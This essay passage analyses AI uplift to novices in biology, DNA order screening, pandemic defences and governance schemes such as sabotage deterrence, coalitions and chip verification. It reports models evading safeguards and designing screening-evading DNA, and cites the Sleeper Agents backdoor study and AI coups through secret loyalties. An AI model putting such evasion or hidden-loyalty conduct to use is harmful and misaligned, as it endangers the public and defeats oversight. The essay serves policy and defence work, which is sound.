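*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block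 dangerous biology. Participants worked alone, with a harmless virus, on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who graded their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three tasks at the core of the process. In growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

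Only nine people finished, so the trial can't show that AI doesn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial does make a very large effect from those models unlikely, although many people had expected one. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The survey's forecast was that 12 percent would finish without AI and 27 percent with it.

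The result for the group without AI is worrying in itself. Five of its members, about one in fifteen, completed the core tasks in eight weeks without having been taught laboratory work. But they had advantages a terrorist would lack, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and never asked them to join the steps into one process.

Biologists often attribute failures like these to *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire only by doing the work. That explanation fits the finding that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the transcripts and notebooks and found that the AI had often given wrong advice. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set before starting any hands-on work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested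 materials, only 29 then used the right pieces with the right method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

Of the 29 people who chose a workable plan, 12 succeeded at the manual part of the task, a rate of 41 percent. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, which implied a rate of only 21 percent. If good advice had given all 60 participants a workable plan, and all had been as skilled as those 29, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because people who notice bad advice may also be more careful at manual work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is weak protection, because the simplest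 kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

AI already helps much more with biology that people do at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets where the two groups could be compared, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI often did better alone than with a novice's help. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

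So in 2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge, but few beginners could use it to complete laboratory work. Automation might close that gap. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. If AI can run real automated laboratories, people with access to one will need less manual skill.

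### What the developers report

According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. That is near or above the top of the range Hong and colleagues found for hands-on tasks in the same period. Later models do better at planning. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people using the model for a virology planning exercise made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Opus 4.6. None of them produced a complete protocol.

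By August 2026 Anthropic was more worried. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Anthropic launched the model with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. It later narrowed the filter, which reduced these diversions by about 85 percent in its tests, but the filter still diverts questions about virology. Legitimate scientists therefore can't yet use Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

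Anthropic also judged that another model, Mythos 5, could not yet help people create novel weapons. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and it thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Outsiders have little to check such judgments against. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* points out that Anthropic's similar conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1, may rest on tests with fewer than ten experts.

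These assessments focus more on skilled people than on beginners. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that they should, because help for experts comes first and matters more. In the earlier calculation of residual attackers, such help would raise each capable group's chance of success before it raised the number of groups. It would also help governments, and Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs.

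Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries. They report mixed evidence on whether AI helps attackers in practice. One OpenAI model, they write, outperformed 94 percent of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and only 3 percent of 375 specialized biological AI tools had any safeguards. In their chapter on biological weapons, they don't say whether AI favors attackers or defenders. The chapter predates Anthropic's findings about Mythos and Fable.

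Attackers probably have the advantage today, but the trials don't show this, because they measure only how much AI helps with an attack. The balance between attack and defense also depends on what it would cost to stop the attack or contain the disease. The current advantage seems to come less from AI than from contagion and from how little countries have spent preparing for it.

### Screening orders for DNA

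Companies make DNA to order for laboratories. They can screen orders, a form of suppression, by comparing each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is, but they don't do this reliably. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, notes that American rules improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind every private provider. It wants companies to verify their customers, keep their lists current and report suspicious orders.

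Suppose the MIT figures were reversed, so that 36 companies refused such an order and two filled it. An attacker who tried companies at random would meet 12 refusals on average before finding a seller. If companies had to report each refusal, the police would have 12 chances to investigate. But an attacker who already knew which two companies didn't screen would meet no refusals. Mandatory reporting therefore helps much more against careless attackers than against well-informed ones.

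One country's refusal to comply matters little if it has no DNA industry. But if its companies ship to anyone in the world, attackers everywhere can buy from them, and an attacker could also move there. Other governments could ban imports from companies that don't screen, though small parcels are hard to police. Suppliers of the machines and chemicals used to make DNA could refuse to sell to those companies, which would work as long as few countries produce such equipment. A few exporting countries would then have a good deal of control without a hegemon. That control would weaken if laboratories bought small machines to make their own DNA. The Course Correct concedes that regulating the safety features of those machines is hard.

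Amodei is generally skeptical of international cooperation on AI, but he thinks biological weapons may be an exception because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". A government with its own weapons program might agree with him and still refuse to admit inspectors to its laboratories. It could more easily accept screening of commercial orders, so a treaty limited to screening might get more signatures than a broader one.

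AI may also make the lists less useful. In Anthropic's tests, according to *Section 2*, Mythos Preview could design DNA that assembled correctly or DNA that got past screening, but it couldn't reliably design DNA that did both. Screening companies are working on software that predicts what a sequence would do, instead of only checking whether it matches a known one. Screening orders doesn't stop someone who already has access to a pathogen, such as Ivins, who worked in a government laboratory that kept anthrax.

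### Could better defenses stop measles?

If suppression fails, defenders have to slow the spread of the disease. Epidemiologists describe spread with the *reproduction number*, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1. Measles, among the most contagious diseases known, has a reproduction number of about 12 to 18 where nobody is immune.

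Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger general immunity by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, the total is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

This would bring measles' reproduction number down to between 0.67 and 1. At 0.67, each infected person starts a chain of three cases on average, counting the first. At exactly 1, an outbreak doesn't grow, but it can last a long time. Buterin offers these factors as rough guesses, so each is worth comparing with what researchers have found.

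**Cleaner air.** Several studies come close to his factor of 4. Beginning in 1937, William Wells and colleagues installed ultraviolet lamps near the ceilings of classrooms around Philadelphia. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13 percent of susceptible children caught the disease in classrooms with lamps, compared with 54 percent in classrooms without them. Rod Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a hospital ward in Lima to guinea pigs. Tuberculosis infected 35 percent of the animals breathing untreated air and 9.5 percent of those breathing air from the ward while ultraviolet lamps were on. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms and found that students' risk of catching Covid-19 was at least 74 percent lower, an almost fourfold reduction, in classrooms with mechanical ventilation.

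Other results are weaker. Later trials of ultraviolet lamps in schools in New York State and England found little benefit, perhaps because the children also infected each other on buses and at home. In Georgia, elementary schools that improved their ventilation in 2020 had 39 percent fewer Covid-19 cases than schools that didn't. A randomized trial of ultraviolet lamps in shared areas of South Australian care homes, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, found a small drop in respiratory infections that could have been due to chance.

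A factor of 4 is therefore plausible for a room but high for a whole population. Suppose that 60 percent of infections happen in public buildings and 40 percent at home. If cleaner air cuts infections in public buildings by a factor of 4 and nothing changes at home, 15 + 40 = 55 percent of the original infections remain, so the overall factor is 1.8. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that *far-UVC*, ultraviolet light intended for use while people are in the room, removed about 98 percent of the airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber. But even if far-UVC lamps stopped every infection in public buildings, the overall factor would only reach 2.5. To get to 4, people would need clean air at home too.

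**Rapid detection.** To cut transmission by a factor of 3, isolation has to prevent two thirds of onward infections. If 80 percent of infected people isolate completely once they learn they are infected, they have to learn it before causing a sixth of the infections they would cause without isolating. Waiting for symptoms would often be too late. Xi He and colleagues (2020) estimated that 44 percent of Covid-19 transmission happened before symptoms began, so even if everyone had isolated perfectly as soon as they had symptoms, transmission would have fallen by a factor of only 2.3. This is why Buterin wants passive sensors that detect an infection without anyone having to feel ill or take a test.

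Slovakia briefly came close to a factor of 3 in late 2020, when it gave rapid Covid-19 tests to most of its population. Martin Pavelka and colleagues (2021) found that infections fell by 58 percent within a week in counties with two rounds of testing, or by about 70 percent compared with the level expected if growth had continued. But people who tested positive had to quarantine with their households, other restrictions were in force, and cases rose again that winter. The test also existed only because scientists had known about the virus for most of a year. A new pathogen has to be detected before anyone can develop a test for it. The Belfer Center says that health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread, and it recommends monitoring wastewater and sampling the air for unfamiliar genetic material.

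**Stronger immunity** is the smallest factor and has the least support. Buterin means a general boost to the airways' defenses that would work before there was a vaccine for the particular disease. Some researchers hoped that BCG, an old tuberculosis vaccine, would provide this kind of boost against Covid-19. In a trial with nearly 4,000 health workers, Laure Pittet and colleagues (2023) found that it didn't. Within six months, about 15 percent of those given BCG had symptomatic Covid-19, compared with 12 percent of those given a placebo. Other ways of strengthening immunity might work, but a cautious planner would set this factor at 1 for now.

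### Do the factors multiply?

Multiplying assumes that each measure removes the same share of whatever infections the others leave. That assumption fails when two measures protect the same places. Suppose again that 60 of every 100 infections happen in public buildings and 40 at home. Clean air in public buildings cuts total infections by a factor of 1.8 by itself. Isolation that prevents five sixths of the infections in public buildings, but none at home, leaves 10 + 40 = 50, a factor of 2. The product of the two factors is 3.6, but together the measures leave 2.5 infections in public buildings and all 40 at home, a factor of only about 2.4.

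One measure can also make another more effective. Slower spread gives laboratories more time to develop a test, and a sensor in a ventilation system can show which building has a problem. But people who feel safe behind a filter may be less careful about isolating. The table ignores these effects and multiplies the factors, to show how much the result depends on their size. It uses a basic reproduction number of 15 for measles and 3 for a disease about as contagious as the original strain of Covid-19.

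| Assumption | Air | Detection | Immunity | Combined factor | Measles falls to | Original Covid-19 falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's figures | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 18 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Clean air in public buildings only | 1.8 | 3 | 1.5 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Weaker detection, no immunity boost | 1.8 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Patchy measures | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 1.5 |

Buterin's claim about measles holds only if nearly everything goes right. But cutting transmission by a combined factor of 3.6, a fifth of his estimate, would be enough to stop a disease like early Covid-19. The main uncertainty is how contagious a deliberately altered pathogen could be, which researchers have good reason not to test. Filters and lamps also do little against diseases that spread by touch, food or insects.

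A country that got the reproduction number below 1 would be reasonably safe even if its neighbors had done nothing. Travelers would keep bringing the disease in, but at 0.67, a thousand infected arrivals would lead to about 3,000 cases in total and no epidemic. This is probably the strongest reply to the claim that biological defense requires a hegemon, because a country's filters would still work if another country were careless, whereas one careless country can undermine screening. However, this wouldn't help people in countries that can't afford the filters.

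### How long deployment would take

Weaker measures can still help by delaying an epidemic until a vaccine is ready. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If each infected person passes a disease on after about five days, there would be 20 rounds of infection in that time. With a reproduction number of 3, one case would in theory lead to more than 3 billion new infections in the twentieth round, so the epidemic would already have passed through most of the world. With a reproduction number of 1.2, one case would lead to about 38 new infections in that round. Manufacturers would still need months to produce and distribute enough doses, and a release that infected thousands of people at once would leave less time.

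AI can speed up the research. OpenAI launched its Rosalind Biodefense program in May 2026, as Buntz reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says the company pays for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to build defenses such as screening software and early-warning systems. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is exploring how AI can help it find medical countermeasures, and the vaccine coalition also has access to the model. Qualified developers anywhere can apply, but OpenAI offers government access only to selected agencies in the United States and allied countries. OpenAI has announced aims and partners but no measured results, so it is too early to tell how much time the program saves.

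Improving ventilation requires physical work that an AI model cannot do. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 41 percent of American school districts needed to update or replace heating, ventilation and cooling systems in at least half of their schools. Work on that scale takes years and competes with schools' other needs. Funding for biodefense is also uncertain. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* lists three new biosecurity companies that raised a combined $49 million, while the US government's 2026 budget proposal would have cut $361 million from BARDA, the federal agency that funds vaccines and treatments for emergencies.

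Buildings may therefore not be ready in time. If open-weight models trail the frontier in biology by about as much as AISI found they do in hacking, then during 2027 anyone may be able to download a model with Fable 5's abilities but without its filters. Governments that want some protection by then would have to start with what they can buy and store now, such as respirators for essential workers and portable air filters, and refit buildings later.

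## Whether a hegemon, a coalition or a treaty could be built and held in check

Refitting buildings and replacing old software will take years. Until then, somebody would have to keep the most dangerous AI away from people who would misuse it and stop any government or company from using its own AI to dominate everyone else. Researchers and officials have proposed four arrangements, which differ mainly in who enforces the rules.

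| Arrangement | Who enforces | Against whom | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader | The leading state or company | Everyone else | Rivals attack it first, or it abuses its power |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Each major power | Any rival that tries to dominate | Rivals notice too late, or sabotage starts a war |
| Governing coalition | A few powers together | Outsiders and each other | Members deadlock, fall out or exploit everyone else |
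| Verified agreement | Inspectors and monitored chips find violations, and the members punish them | Every country that signs | Cheats use hidden chips, or nobody punishes them |

### A decisive lead for the democracies

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, so the democracies had to reach it well before China. He wanted a comfortable lead so that the leader could give up some of it to work on safety. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use better AI to become militarily superior and share the benefits with countries that joined, until the holdouts had little reason to stay out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still insists that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

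A lead in AI helps against misuse only if the leader uses it to police other countries. A terrorist group with a downloaded model is just as dangerous whether America is one month or three years ahead of China. The leader would therefore also have to make every other country monitor its own laboratories and chips, and by then the leader would be a hegemon.

The present lead is probably too short for the leader to dominate. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the earlier example, where the attacker needed new factories and the defender needed mostly software, the follower could survive a lag of up to 24 months. To dominate, the leader would need a much longer lead or a much quicker way to win,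 such as hacking.

Rivals might also act before the leader finished. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a US congressional commission's suggestion of a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They picture a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily find, with a staff that would have to include many Chinese nationals among its top researchers. They expect that China would try to stop the project, and note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But the United States didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so a leader might succeed even though rivals are likely to resist.

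### Control over chips

Plans to lengthen the lead usually rely on restricting access to chips, because very few companies can make the best ones. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, though not consistently. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful AI chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

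Restrictions on sales also left a loophole, since Chinese companies could rent chips abroad without importing any. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such data centers entirely. If that time grew from six months to twelve, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, even if each release were as good as before.

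This rule makes a lead for one country more likely. It targets Chinese companies, but it may also affect small groups, because several of the best open-weight models are Chinese. If those models fall further behind, so does everyone who downloads them, which gives defenders more time to prepare against terrorists and the United States more time to get ahead of its rivals. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing their models, chip controls can't easily hold back small groups without also widening the gap between the major powers, a gap that should stay small if the aim is a world of many defenders.

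### When nobody has to be persuaded

A leader would need to be restrained even if its AI worked perfectly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought describe three ways AI could help a few people seize power. A head of state or a company could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that appears to serve an institution. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else has weaker AI.

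The first of these needs only obedient AI and a commander who wants to stay in power. Past attempts have often failed because other people wouldn't cooperate. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to parliament, but legislators got inside and voted to end it less than three hours later. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

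Companies depend on people's cooperation too. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The employees had more power than the board, despite its formal authority. AI engineers that did whatever their operator intended would never threaten to leave, and robot soldiers wouldn't delay carrying out orders.

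Davidson and colleagues recommend that military AI refuse illegal orders, that outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, and that several independent bodies have access to the strongest systems. An AI that refuses illegal orders is not fully obedient, and this safeguard works only if the commander can't rewrite the law. Audits may miss a loyalty that stays hidden until a particular signal appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior.

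The same concerns apply to a leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for slower progress while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei is sincere, the next chief executive may not be, so Karpf's objection to letting the industry police itself still holds.

All these safeguards are easier to put in place before anyone is dominant. A hegemon could remove them, and nobody has yet explained how it could credibly promise to give up its power later.

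### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer that no state become a hegemon. Their central idea is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals can sabotage the project. They might start by covertly hacking into the data center to degrade a training run, and if that fails they could bomb the building. Since every state knows this, none should expect such an attempt to succeed.

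Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, because a large AI project is much easier to damage than to protect. To keep the threat from causing a war, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would respond to specific actions. They also want data centers built far from cities, with enough openness about what happens inside them to prevent false alarms.

Mutual assured destruction threatened retaliation for a nuclear attack, which nobody could overlook. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires a government to strike first, at a building where engineers might be training either a medical assistant or a system for designing weapons. The government has to work out which one they are training, agree on a response and act before the project finishes. If the signs become clear only two months before the project finishes and the government needs three months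 to agree on a response, its threat isn't credible.

Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. Suppose a project needs 12 months of undisturbed work, and each successful act of sabotage sets it back three months. Rivals who succeed four times a year can stall it indefinitely. If they succeed only once a year, the project makes nine months of progress a year and finishes after about 16 months. Keeping a copy of the model elsewhere would reduce the damage.

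A strike can make the target more determined. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret nuclear weapons program. AI developers might respond to a strike by moving underground. If training became cheap enough, they could instead divide their work among many ordinary data centers, leaving saboteurs no single target to hit.

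Governments might also be unwilling to carry out the threat. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 and decided against it, partly because it feared a war on the peninsula. A strike on China or the United States would be much more dangerous, since both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. MAIM might still discourage a cautious government, because even a small chance of losing a data center worth tens of billions of dollars, or of starting a war, is a good reason to negotiate. It would do less to deter a leader who expected to win within months.

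The threat of sabotage wouldn't deter a terrorist with a rented server, so Hendrycks and colleagues also want the major powers to keep dangerous AI from small groups. They think attackers have the advantage in biology and against power grids and water systems, where old software can go unpatched for years, but not against products that update often, such as the Chrome browser. They conclude that everyone should have technology that favors defense, but not technology that favors attack and could cause a catastrophe.

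This requires governments that are preparing to sabotage each other's AI projects to help each other track chips. They might do so, as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against nuclear proliferation during the Cold War while aiming missiles at each other. But deterrence gives no single power a peaceful way to make a careless country guard its chips, so several powers would have to act together.

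### A few powers acting together

Kokotajlo compares the governing body he wants to the UN Security Council, and accepts that his body would dominate everyone else. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a decision, which protects them from each other but also lets one of them block action that the others consider urgent.

To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose five powers vote on whether to use force against a dangerous AI project. Each votes independently, with a 90 percent chance of supporting force if it is justified and a 20 percent chance if it is an abuse of power.

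| Votes needed | Chance of taking a justified action | Chance of taking an abusive action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.03% |

Giving all five members a veto makes abuse very rare but blocks about 40% of justified actions. Requiring four votes out of five looks better, although great powers have rarely agreed to let others outvote them on matters of security. The example also assumes that the members have different interests. If all five would gain from exploiting the rest of the world, their votes wouldn't be independent, and a veto wouldn't protect anyone outside the group.

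A joint monopoly of the United States and China would be easier to negotiate than a coalition of five, but it does worse in this example. If both members must agree, the chance of a justified action is 81 percent and the chance of an abusive one is 4 percent, both worse than when four of five members must agree.

The United States and China could in principle control most of the world's AI together. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power of the AI supercomputers Epoch knew of, and China about 15 percent. This imbalance is an obstacle to an agreement, because China may suspect that the agreement would make its inferiority permanent.

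Something similar happened with nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work and punish violators, with no veto for the great powers. The United States would destroy its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy them first, and didn't want to lose its veto over punishment. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

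Cooperation between the United States and China remains limited. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that days later the president rejected calls for the two countries to work together on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. A hotline can keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't commit either side to enforcing anything.

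Another way to avoid a hegemon is to keep a small number of powerful AIs and widen political control over them. If a thousand groups share control of one AI, each has only a vote, so no single group can use it to attack as it could with its own copy. Sharing control would therefore reduce the danger of one person seizing power without giving an AI to everyone who still wants to attack, as spreading the AIs would.

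How much this helps depends on who gets a vote. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee of government and company officials controls the leading AI, and a few of its members could agree to take over. A legislature, courts and several foreign governments would be harder to corrupt all at once, but slower to act. Votes matter only if the people who run the computers obey them. The system might need digital keys from several bodies that distrust each other before it would carry out a dangerous order.

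### Checking an agreement

An agreement among rivals has to survive their suspicion that others are cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss voluntary moratoriums for this reason. Armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and without verification, each side would assume the other was continuing in secret.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. By the earlier formula for deterring theft, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from cheating undetected and *L* the loss from being caught. But the gain here could be dominance over the world. If a government valued that at nine times the loss, inspectors would need a more than 90 percent chance of catching the cheating.

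Inspectors could reach that figure by checking chips at random, provided they know where the chips are. Suppose a forbidden training run uses 1 percent of a country's registered chips. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99 percent chance of not being used in the run, so the chance that inspectors check *n* chips and find none that were is about 0.99^*n*. With 230 chips this falls just below 10 percent, which gives inspectors the 90 percent chance of detection they need. If the run uses only 0.1 percent of the chips, they have to check about 2,300.

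Chips that aren't on the register are a much bigger problem. If the cheat has a one in five chance of running the whole project on hidden chips, no number of inspections of registered chips can raise the chance of detection above 80 percent. Iraq's nuclear program shows that the worry is realistic. International inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, but learned how large its secret program was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

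James Petrie and colleagues (2025) propose building the checks into the hardware, with what they call *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*. A sealed case would hold the AI chip and a second processor, which would check the chip's work against an agreed set of rules. The processor could then issue a certificate that the owner could use to prove to other countries that a training run had stayed within the limit, without revealing anything else about the model. Under a stricter agreement, the processor could block forbidden work automatically. If someone opened the case, the device would disable itself.

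Such chips could also protect the balance of power. For example, they might be designed to train a model above an agreed size only if several rival governments had signed the request. Each government could then be confident that no other was about to pull ahead. Buterin's proposed pause button relies on a similar idea.

Nobody has shown that the seals would hold against a government. In October 2025 academic researchers with physical access to a server used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. The proposed cases are meant to prevent this kind of tampering, but a state that owned thousands of the chips could take apart as many as it liked. Data centers already contain millions of chips without any such mechanism, and a country able to make its own chips could leave it out.

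Another danger is that a government could capture the keys used to sign the rules, then shut down every other country's AI and keep its own running, which would make it a hegemon almost immediately. Requiring several rivals to sign reduces this risk but, as in the voting example, also makes it easier for one of them to block a change that everyone else needs.

Hardware checks would help least against small groups. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, but running it takes far fewer. Once somebody has published a dangerous model, a group can run it on older equipment that no treaty covers. The checks could delay when such a model becomes public, by making sure that anyone able to train one keeps it secure, but they can't recall it afterwards.

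Governments have started with something less ambitious. The Chip Security Act, a bill already in Congress before mid-2026, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among three chip bills that Amodei supports. The location data would give inspectors a register to sample from, but the bill is meant to stop smuggling to China, which has no reason to help enforce it.

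People can check some things that chips can't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether it kept its promises. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. But such access doesn't ensure that problems get fixed. The Federal Reserve's supervisors saw many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank but didn't force the bank to fix them. When it collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

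### Slowing down in late 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Better security helps prevent misuse, because a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards.

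The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, even though six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Smaller experiments continue in the meantime. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of training and be using its computers for the next stage of the same models. Outsiders can't easily tell, which is an argument for giving evaluators inside access.

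By itself, the delay is one leading company restraining itself, and the company can reverse it at any time. Amodei presents it as a first step toward a law that would also bind his American competitors, with audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei would still let individual states pass stricter rules and keep companies liable for the harm they cause. Amodei also wants democratic governments to coordinate, and to seek agreement with authoritarian ones where possible. Since he would keep the export controls on chips throughout, his plan moves toward a governing coalition of democracies with a lead over China.

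Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a different proposal on the day Amodei announced the delay. They want the leading companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

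They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives the actual next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Inspectors could calculate it with little compute, using a secret set of texts.

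Perplexity doesn't directly measure danger. Of two models that predict text equally well, one can be much better at hacking if its developer trained it for that. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's scores in December but argued that the measure is easy to game and that using it would push companies toward other kinds of training that it doesn't capture.

A shared limit on performance would let followers catch up while the leader waited, which would make it harder for anyone to become a hegemon. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists preventing a concentration of power among the benefits of competition, and a limit would help keep the competition close. But the followers would include the makers of open-weight models. If the limit were high enough for a model to help start a pandemic, small groups would eventually have that ability too. Altman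 and Brockman's proposal therefore moves toward an agreement among many comparable actors, but it does not yet include verification. It would reduce misuse only if the limit were low enough or came with strict controls on publishing models.

Many people in the industry want the government to do the enforcing. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors, and companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Amodei says some kinds of coordination will need government support for legal reasons.

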